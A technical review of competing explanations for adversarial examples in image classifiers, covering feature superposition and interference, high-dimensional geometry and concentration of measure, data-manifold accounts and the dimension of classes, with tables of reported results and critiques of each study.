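ResNet-18, a common image classifier, chooses between ImageNet's 1,000 classes using the 512 values in its next-to-last layer. At most 512 directions in that layer can be perpendicular to one another, so some classes have to overlap. Representing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. If overlapping features interfere with one another, an attacker could distort the network's estimate of one feature by slightly changing many others. The network would then be fragile because of how it stores its features, even if each feature were robust by itself.

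### Overlap and interference

Here a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, and a layer represents it by a direction in the space of its activations. If feature i has the value aᵢ and the direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, then the layer's activations h are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. A later layer can estimate feature j by measuring how far h extends along vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ).

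The product vᵢ·vⱼ is the overlap between two features, and the sum is the interference. Perpendicular features have zero overlap, so they don't interfere.

Three features in a plane cannot all be perpendicular. If their directions are 120° apart, each pair has an overlap of −1/2. Raising the first two features by ε each lowers the reading of the third by ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, although the third feature has not changed.

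On ordinary inputs this arrangement can work perfectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only one of the three features is active, with a value of t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero. But if all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the layer's activations are the same as when none is active. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are zero on most inputs.

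The interference can be much larger when there are many features. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the sum of the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of different directions is at least d(d − m)/m. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, that is 9,000 spread over 999,000 pairs, so the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.095. If every overlap has this size, an attacker who changes each of the other 999 features by ε, choosing the signs so that the effects add up, shifts the reading of one feature by about 95ε. With random signs, the shift has a standard deviation of only about 3ε. The calculation is the same as for a linear unit, with overlaps in place of weights.

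Suppose active features have a value of 1 and ten are active at a time. The interference is then typically about 0.3, and adding a constant of −0.6 before the ReLU removes most of it. An attacker who changes every feature by 0.01 can shift the reading by 0.95, which is enough to outweigh the constant.

The effect is smaller when the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change. A change of length r to one feature shifts that feature's reading by r. If the directions are spread as evenly as possible, spreading a change of the same length over all 1,000 features can shift the reading by √(1,000/100) × r, or about 3.2r. Both calculations assume that the attacker can set each feature separately. In an image classifier, the attacker controls only pixels, and changing one pixel may affect many features at once.

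### Attacks through harmless features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that a perturbation works by reversing patterns that predict the class. Superposition also allows attacks through features unrelated to the two classes involved. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three classes whose directions in a plane are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). Suppose the true class is the one with the most evidence in the input, and an attacker adds 0.1 to the evidence for class 3.

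| | Evidence before | Score before | Evidence after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| Class 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Class 3 | 0 | −0.07 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The network's answer changes from class 2 to class 1, although the evidence for both is unchanged and class 2 still has the most.

The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature does not distinguish brittleness caused by superposition from a brittle pattern in the data. A class score is a function of the input that predicts the label, so it counts as non-robust if an attacker can reverse it, even when the evidence behind it is robust. The superposition case resembles Goh's mixtures of a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. Feature averaging also produces a brittle sum of robust features, but it combines them because they share a label, whereas features in superposition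 overlap because the layer has too few dimensions. The same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on what it overlaps with.

### The first toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, linked superposition to adversarial examples using a very small network. It compresses a list of sparse features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

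h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions, so WᵀW contains their overlaps. Without superposition, its first row is (1, 0, 0, …), and only the first input affects the first output. With superposition, the row looks more like (1, 0.1, −0.1, …), so an attacker can change the first output by perturbing all the other inputs. More training data would not necessarily help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data.

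The network stores more features when they are sparser. Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations up to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient attacks worked poorly because, as in Network B, the ReLUs were off 99% of the time on very sparse inputs and gave no gradient. So they calculated the best attack on each output and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They estimated that number by dividing the sum of the squared weights by the number of dimensions, m, which works because learned features have directions of length about 1.

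Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, because other theories explain them without it. They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition, but eliminating it required perturbations with a norm 80% as large as the input's.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested the link in both directions, using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They varied superposition by training 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. Their main attack added a little noise to get past inactive ReLUs, then took one gradient step, again with a limit of 10% of the average input length. They compared each network with the one whose features were always active, which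 had no superposition.

Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. When Gorton and Lewis used the attack of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation was about 0.99. With the gradient attack, vulnerability clearly dipped in one case, where features settled into pairs with opposite directions. In such a pair, each feature interferes with only one other, and the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it whenever the other feature is inactive. This may explain the dip, but Gorton and Lewis leave the question open.

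They then trained similar networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. An attack activated many overlapping features at once in the ordinary network but few in the robust one. The robust networks were often more robust than their features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

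The first experiment has a weakness, because changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis think this biases the experiment against their result, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs on for an attacker to exploit. The second experiment avoids the problem by comparing networks at the same sparsity, but adversarial training may make a network robust in ways other than reducing superposition.

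### Predicting the best perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues studied classification instead of reconstruction. In their artificial task, the input has one block of mostly zero values per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A network compresses the input linearly into m dimensions and then computes a score for each of k classes, where k is larger than m. It classifies more than 95% of inputs correctly. Because the rule for the correct class is known, the team could recompute that class after each attack and reject any perturbation that had changed it.

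The best perturbation follows from the weights. Let W be the matrix that compresses the input, and let s and t be the directions of the original class and the target class. A perturbation δ changes the gap between the two scores by

(t − s)·Wδ = (Wᵀ(t − s))·δ.

For a fixed Euclidean length, this is largest when δ points along Wᵀ(t − s). An input value that belongs to a third class, with direction v, therefore changes in proportion to v·(t − s). If all the directions are perpendicular, v·(t − s) is zero, and the attack changes only the evidence for the two classes involved.

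In the three-class example, the best attack from class 2 to class 1 changes the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the ratio 1 : −1 : 1.41, so the largest change is to class 3, which is neither the original class nor the target. The attack reaches the network's decision boundary at a length of 0.05, but a perturbation must have a length of at least 0.07 to change the true class.

Stevinson and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbations this formula gives and those that projected gradient descent found. The cosine is 1 when two perturbations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They also tested a version that adds a constant and a ReLU to the decoder, the part of the network that computes the scores.

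| Classes | Dimensions | Cosine, linear decoder | Cosine, ReLU decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | – |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Random directions had a cosine of about 0. The team left out the smallest ReLU network because some of its output units switched off early in training and stayed off. Attacks that do not use the network's gradient also matched the formula, though less closely.

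The close match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. The formula gives the best perturbation for any linear network, including one whose features are all perpendicular, so the match mainly shows that projected gradient descent works well. The ReLU decoder makes little difference to this argument, because it is linear wherever its units are on. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

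In one control, the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. The network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In another control, the team forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

### More targets or less room?

An attacker has more targets in a network with more features, so superposition could correlate with vulnerability even without interference. A second set of results from Stevinson and colleagues helps separate the effect of having more targets from the effect of interference. They trained networks with two or five dimensions on different numbers of classes and measured accuracy under attack with a budget of 0.2.

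| Classes per dimension | Two dimensions | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% (2 classes) | 92.0% (5 classes) |
| 2 | 75.8% (4 classes) | 87.2% (10 classes) |
| 3 | 31.0% (6 classes) | 59.0% (15 classes) |
| 4 | 11.1% (8 classes) | 33.5% (20 classes) |

Within each column, accuracy falls as the number of classes rises, which either explanation would predict. Between columns, however, accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but only 11.1% with eight classes in two. The five-dimensional network was far more robust despite having more targets, so crowding matters in this task and the number of targets cannot be the whole explanation.

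Crowding is hard to isolate completely. A layer with more features than dimensions cannot store them all perpendicularly, so every uncrowded comparison network must have either a wider layer or fewer features. A wider layer may also improve robustness in other ways. A cleaner test would keep the width and the number of features fixed and change only how the feature directions are arranged.

### Indirect measurements in real networks

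Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large image classifier, so researchers estimate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large dictionary.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on existing ImageNet ResNet18 networks, which had been trained with ℓ2 attack budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With 8, 16 or 32 directions allowed at a time, the autoencoders consistently reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take the lower error as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. Another possible explanation is that adversarially trained networks ignore fine detail, which could make their activations simpler and easier to reconstruct by any method, whether or not their features overlap less.

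They also counted how many dictionary directions were active for ordinary and attacked images.

| Part of the network | Ordinary images | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

Projected gradient descent multiplied the number of active directions in the last stage by 2.8, as expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features. However, the one-step attack raised that number by less than 2%. If the one-step attack also fooled the network on most images, as it usually does with undefended networks, errors do not require a large rise in active features. An autoencoder may also use more directions simply because attacked images differ from its training images.

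Stevinson and colleagues tested whether autoencoders capture what an attack changes. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. On successfully attacked images, accuracy rose from 0% to only 1% or 2% in three of the layers they tested, and to 11% in a late layer. The dictionary directions therefore carry most of the attack's effect, but this does not show that their overlap causes it.

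For their main test on images, they looked at the final layer, where the weights give the direction for each class, rather than using autoencoders. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with only 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they took the eight classes other than the original and target, and compared the perturbation's estimated effect on each class score with that class's overlap with the direction t − s.

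| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation between the lists | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, blur, noise etc. | Accuracy under attack (2/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell as width increased on three other image datasets and for two other architectures. In a network without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, had a similar effect to reducing width. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

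Part of this pattern follows from how a network computes its scores. A successful attack must move the activations towards the target class and away from the original one, and this changes the other classes' scores according to how much they overlap with that movement. In a two-dimensional layer, the activations can move in few other ways. The correlation shows that interference affects how an attack changes the other classes' scores, but not that interference was necessary for the attack to succeed.

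The last two columns of the table come from a test of whether narrow layers are fragile just because they have less capacity. As width increased, accuracy rose on unaltered, blurred and noisy images but stayed low under attack. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not a general effect of low capacity. But the same figures also suggest that overlap between classes is not its main cause. Average overlap fell from 0.61 with two dimensions to 0.12 with ten, yet the network was hardly more robust. Overlapping features in earlier layers may still have contributed, and a smaller attack budget might have revealed differences in robustness. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

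### Does robust training always reduce superposition?

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it in every network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction with a count of "effective features". They took each dictionary direction's share pᵢ of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder and computed

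F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares of the activation count as 4 features. If one direction has 85% and the other three have 5% each, they count as only about 1.8. Dividing this count, F, by the number of units gives the measure of superposition. In toy networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

Adversarial training raised the number of effective features in some cases and lowered it in others. In small networks trained on two classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), it raised the number to as much as double. With ten classes, it lowered the number by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and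 colleagues suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when capacity is short.

These results need not contradict Gorton and Lewis's, whose ResNet18s had to learn ImageNet's 1,000 classes and probably had less spare capacity. The two teams also used different measures, the error of an autoencoder and a count of effective features, and neither measures how easily an attacker can exploit the overlaps. The count depends on the autoencoder's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons. Still, the late layers of the CIFAR-10 network seem to show that a network can become more robust while storing more features in the same number of units.

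### Which features does robust training drop?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and counted a feature as dropped if its direction had a length below 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested, and the features they kept tended to lie in opposite pairs, an arrangement that causes little interference.

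To find out which features the networks dropped, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2, so that the weaker features represented non-robust ones. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level, while ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest levels.

This result is unsurprising given the sizes of the features. At the highest sparsity level, an active strong feature has a value of about 5.7 and an active weak one about 0.19. The attack budget is a tenth of the average input length, or a little over 0.9. An attacker can therefore change a weak feature by nearly five times its active value, but a strong one by only about a sixth of its value.

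An error in reconstructing a weak feature adds about 900 times less to the loss than a proportionally equal error in a strong feature. The network might therefore drop weak features because losing them adds little to the loss, as well as because they are easy to attack. Giving errors in weak features more weight in the loss would help separate the two reasons. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to remove more features. The task has no class labels, so "non-robust" cannot mean that an attack reverses a feature's correlation with a label.

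If Elimadi is right, the two accounts are partly compatible, but the link between robustness and superposition becomes harder to interpret. Adversarial training could make the network more robust by removing brittle patterns, and reduce superposition only as a side effect. The lower autoencoder error in robust ResNet18s would fit this explanation and the idea that superposition causes the vulnerability equally well.

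### Separating the two accounts

Superposition can also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which is often taken as evidence for shared patterns in the data. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so the best perturbation stays the same. Two networks are therefore vulnerable to the same attacks if their features overlap in the same way, even if their weights differ.

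Stevinson and colleagues showed that the data can produce such similarities. When the input values in their artificial task were independent, networks trained from different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to be active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours were often active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Under both accounts, then, attacks should transfer between networks trained on similar data. The 5% case also suggests that adversarial bugs could arise when an attack exploits an accidental arrangement that other networks do not share.

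When the team took a vision transformer already trained on millions of other images and trained it on CIFAR-10 with a narrow final layer, the order of the classes in that layer varied from run to run. This variation could help test whether overlap between classes or shared data patterns drive the transfer of attacks. If overlap does, attacks should transfer less well between networks with different class orders than between networks with the same order, whereas the order should matter little if shared data patterns do.

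Other experiments don't fit both accounts equally well. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression model was easy to attack although it had no hidden features to overlap, so superposition is not necessary for adversarial examples. Training on the images that Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt from robust features made a network more robust, but those images may have given it fewer features to store, which could also explain the result.

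The relabelling experiments are clearer evidence for patterns in the data, because a new network trained on perturbations that work only through unrelated features should not learn to classify unaltered pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. For a new network to learn about the target class from these combinations, either the features must predict that class, which makes them patterns in the data, or the new network must store them with overlaps similar to those in the original network.

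The artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues would be a good place to test this, because the experimenter knows which input values are evidence for which class. The experimenter could remove the part of each perturbation that changes the evidence for the original and target classes, keep only perturbations that still fool the first network, and train a new network on them with the target labels. If the new network classified unaltered inputs better than chance, interference alone could produce the relabelling result.

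## Is high dimension alone enough to explain adversarial examples?

Some researchers attribute fragility to inputs with too many dimensions, whereas accounts based on superposition attribute it to layers with too few. In its strongest form, the input-dimension argument is that almost every point in a high-dimensional space lies close to the edge of any large region. Every classifier would then have adversarial examples, whatever features it used, and it would hardly matter whether the data contained brittle patterns.

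### Two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task without images. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on.

A ReLU network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack using gradient steps that kept each point on its own sphere, so that its true label could not change, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

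Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness follows from the error rate. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

−Φ⁻¹(μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations, as before. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, that is 0.10. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000.

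The reason is concentration of measure. Errors are as far as possible from typical points when they all sit in one cap around a pole. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a cap that holds even 1% of the surface must extend almost to the equator, which puts it close to most points. In networks of three different designs, errors were nearly as far from typical points as this limit allows.

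The theorem does not explain why the errors exist, and in this task they are avoidable. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network with squared units, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1,

where the z values are rotated input coordinates. It makes no errors if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, the network reached such a solution. With a million examples, most of the 500 coefficients fell outside the range, but their effects cancelled on typical points and the estimated error rate was below 1 in 10 billion.

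*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another nearly perfect classifier for the two spheres, which needs only a modest amount of data and withstands perturbations of up to an eighth of the gap between the spheres. The classifier relies on high dimension, where two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about 1.41r apart, so distances between points reveal the radius.

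On MNIST, errors could lie much farther from the digits than networks' errors do. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), which estimated concentration from samples of real datasets, also concludes that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

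### Impossibility results and their assumptions

The theorem about spheres does not apply to a classifier without errors, but Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved results in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that apply even to perfect classifiers. They used the fact that, among all sets that cover half of a sphere, a hemisphere has the fewest points close to it (an isoperimetric inequality). In three dimensions, a hemisphere and everything within 0.1 of it make up 55% of a sphere with radius 1. In 3,072 dimensions, they leave out less than 1 part in 7 million of the sphere.

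Pictures fill a cube, not a sphere, because each value lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier assigns a class to at most half of the cube. For a random picture of that class, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that a perturbation of Euclidean length ε changes the answer, is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this form, which corrects a misprint in the exponent. U is the highest density of the class, on a scale where uniform noise has density 1 everywhere. If the pictures were uniform noise, the probability would be at least 85% for ε = 0.5 and 99% for ε = 1.

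The theorem's guarantee depends on U. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture used only 90% of its range, U would be more than 10¹⁴⁰. The theorem would then guarantee nothing for ε below about 10. An ε of 10 is equivalent to changing every value by about 46 brightness steps, which anyone would notice.

The theorem is also weak for ℓ∞ budgets. For example, if a classifier checks only whether one particular pixel value is above 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change its answer on just 6% of uniformly random inputs. Shafahi and colleagues note that the sets of inputs such a classifier assigns to each class nearly match their bound, so a better proof would not strengthen the bound much.

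*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises the general pattern that if a classifier divides a sphere, ball or cube into a few parts of substantial size, most points lie near a part other than their own. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) replaced the assumption about density with the assumption that a smooth generator turns a list of normally distributed random numbers into a picture. If a classifier splits such lists into two equally likely classes, at least 95% of them lie within 2 units of the other class, however long the lists are. Because the generator is smooth, a small change in the list produces a limited change in the picture. They also proved that some perturbations transfer between accurate classifiers.

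Theorems that hold for every classifier also hold for one that is always right. Any perturbation that changes that classifier's answer must also change the true label. If natural pictures met the theorems' assumptions at an invisible ε, people would see cats turn into dogs after invisible changes. People don't see this, so either natural pictures violate the assumptions or the guaranteed distances are large enough to see.

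Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the data distribution matters more than dimension. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies, and proved that the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier becomes b times as long, so the necessary change per pixel stays the same. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool as the digits grew, whereas the robustness of adversarially trained networks scaled as the theorem predicts. CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable than networks for digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, although both kinds of image have about 3,100 values.

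### Do natural pictures meet the assumptions?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the density assumption on three collections of large images: vegetable seeds, food, and the output of ten image generators. In the third collection, the task is to identify which generator made each image. They shrank the images to several sizes, which changes the number of input values but not the subject. For each class, they measured the volume of a box around all its images, with sides along the directions in which the class varies, and wrote that volume as exp(−λn).

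For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. λ also rose in the other collections, so each class occupies a share of the cube that shrinks at least exponentially with the number of values. With λ = 0.80, the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues applies only when the mean squared change exceeds λ/π, or about 0.25, which means changing a typical value by half the brightness range. Typical attacks on these networks needed a mean squared change between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, or about 0.25 to 2.5 brightness steps for a typical value.

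The volumes are rough estimates. The team had only a few hundred original pictures for most classes and made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them, so the boxes probably miss some real variation. But λ would have to be more than 2,000 times smaller for the guarantee to cover even the larger of these attacks.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved earlier that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised in a small volume. A small volume alone does not make a class safe. The theorem guarantees a robust classifier only if the classes are also far enough apart, and nobody has a practical way to check that separation for natural images.

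The team therefore attacked 192 networks, covering four architectures, four image sizes, and ordinary training plus three defences. The table shows the change needed for 90% of attacks to succeed against the most robust network at each size, converted from their results.

| Pictures | Brightness steps per value, 64 × 64 | Same, 400 × 400 | Euclidean length, 64 × 64 | Same, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
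| Seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generators | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

As pictures grow, the change per value falls, so attacks become harder to see. The total length of the change rises because many more values change. Whether larger pictures are "easier to attack" therefore depends on the measure, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the change per value.

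Even that decline isn't an inevitable result of high dimension. A classifier for large pictures could average neighbouring pixels and pass the smaller picture to the network trained on small pictures. To change a block's average by two steps, an attacker has to change its pixels by two steps on average, so the classifier would be roughly as robust per value as the small network, with the same lower accuracy. The networks in the experiment were less robust than this, which suggests that their architecture or training was responsible, though Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open.

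They also studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to get one particular wrong class. Under the same density assumption, and if every class occupies at least a share V of the cube, they proved that choosing the target adds a distance of about √(ln(1/V)/π). This is 0.86 for a share of 10% and 1.5 for a share of 0.1%, in any number of dimensions. Changing every value in a picture by a fixed amount moves the picture farther when it has more values, so the extra distance becomes relatively small as pictures grow.

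Since real classes violate the density assumption, the experiments are more informative than the proof. Averaged over target classes, a targeted attack on the seed pictures needed 3.8 times the squared change of an untargeted one at the smallest size and 2.3 times at the largest. The ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6 for food, while for the generators it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 and then rose to 3.9. The extra change that a targeted attack needs is modest, but it has not come close to vanishing.

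### Leaving the data manifold

Other explanations start from the small number of ways real pictures vary. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) estimates that CIFAR-10 pictures vary locally in 9 to 32 independent directions, out of 3,072. The thin set on which the pictures lie is called the data manifold. A network learns to classify points on the manifold, but the training loss does little to constrain its scores elsewhere.

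Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that decision boundaries tilt towards the data manifold and so pass close to the data along directions in which the data barely vary. Suppose the first input value equals the label, +1 or −1, and the second stays within 0.001 of zero. The sign of x₁ + 20x₂ classifies every such input correctly. However, the boundary x₁ + 20x₂ = 0 is only about 0.05 away from these inputs, whereas the boundary x₁ = 0 is 1 away.

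In this example, the tilt is a bug if x₂ is unrelated to the label, because it then reflects no pattern in the data. But if x₂ is +0.001 for one class and −0.001 for the other, x₂ is a useful feature because it predicts the label perfectly, and a non-robust one because an attacker can reverse its sign with a tiny change.

Haldar and colleagues summarise the dimpled manifold model of Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel. In this model, the decision boundary first settles along the manifold during training, then forms shallow dimples around clusters of pictures so that each cluster is on the correct side. This leaves every picture close to the boundary, and the shortest way across leads off the manifold.

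Haldar and colleagues analysed such off-manifold attacks on two-layer ReLU networks trained until they converge. Their data form clusters, each with one label. Points vary in d dimensions but sit in a space of D dimensions, and all points in a cluster share a random offset that extends into the extra D − d dimensions. They proved that as D − d grows, the Euclidean length needed for an off-manifold attack levels off, while the change needed in any single input value shrinks towards zero.

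The paper treats the weights behind these attacks as extra constants that carry no information about the d-dimensional signal. But all points in a cluster, including new test points, share its offset, and the cluster determines the label, so the offset predicts the label. The attack in the proof moves along the sum of the offsets, each multiplied by its label. This sum is a useful, non-robust feature by the formal definition. In this model, the attack therefore still depends on brittle patterns, which the dimension gap makes possible.

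An off-manifold attack can also work without exploiting any pattern. In the earlier theorem about data in a linear subspace, the weights outside the subspace are left over from random initialization. Haldar and colleagues argue that these weights stop mattering if training fully converges.

Their MNIST experiments give better evidence for a purely geometric effect. They added a plain grey border to every digit, which adds pixels but no predictive pattern, and networks trained on the larger pictures were easier to fool. In another experiment, networks that told dogs from churches became more vulnerable as the resolution rose from 64 to 320 pixels per side, although the estimated number of independent directions stayed near 30.

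Leaving the manifold cannot be the whole explanation, however, since Gilmer and colleagues found errors without ever leaving the sphere.

### How much of image space does a class fill?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) look at the network's classes instead of the data's. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. To sample this set, they start from uniform noise and follow the gradient that raises the class's probability until it passes 90%.

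They measure the dimension of the samples mainly by the participation ratio,

(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_D)² / (v₁² + v₂² + … + v_D²),

where the v values are the variances along perpendicular directions. Ten equal variances give 10. If one variance is 9 and the other nine are 1, the ratio is 3.6. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound for sets of high dimension.

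| Network and pictures | Input values | Participation ratio, network's class | Participation ratio, natural pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

The neighbour-based measure gave a dimension of at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural pictures. Results were similar for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. With CLIP, a string of random letters produced as large a set as "a photo of a bedroom". The samples looked like noise.

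Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a class fills so much of image space that every picture lies close to it. They support this with a toy model in which the class is a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random input to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points differ by an average squared amount of 1/6 in each coordinate. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, so a perturbation has to cover the full difference there, which gives the first term. In the other d directions it only has to reach the ellipsoid's surface, which gives the second.

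The squared distance is about 500 for small d, and Salvatore and colleagues report that it falls to about 50 when d equals D. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the length of the longest perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. The formula also changes little when d is small. Its first term is 510 for d = 10 and 470 for d = 250, so it does not predict much more robustness for a network whose classes shrink from 250 dimensions to 10.

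The team tested two predictions of the hypothesis on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and both held. More robust networks had lower-dimensional classes, and random noise was farther from a class when the class was lower-dimensional. Distances from natural pictures followed the same trend. Some samples from the most robust networks resembled their class. In one network with 71% accuracy under attack, recognisable horses, dogs and deer came from classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

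These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the sampling method ties dimension to robustness. The participation ratio of N pictures of uniform noise is about D/(1 + D/N). For the million samples used here, that is 3,063 on CIFAR-10 and about 131,000 on ImageNet, almost exactly the values reported for ordinary networks. Gradient ascent evidently moved the noise so little that its spread hardly changed. A robust network needs a larger change, and that change follows the network's gradients, so the samples become more alike and the ratio falls. The experiment shows that small changes alter an ordinary network's output as easily when they start from noise as when they start from pictures, but it does not identify a separate cause of adversarial examples.

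If a network's probabilities change continuously, every input above the 90% threshold has a small ball around it that is also above the threshold. The class therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in every such network, robust or not. The participation ratio measures how evenly one sampling method spreads its results, rather than the class's dimension.

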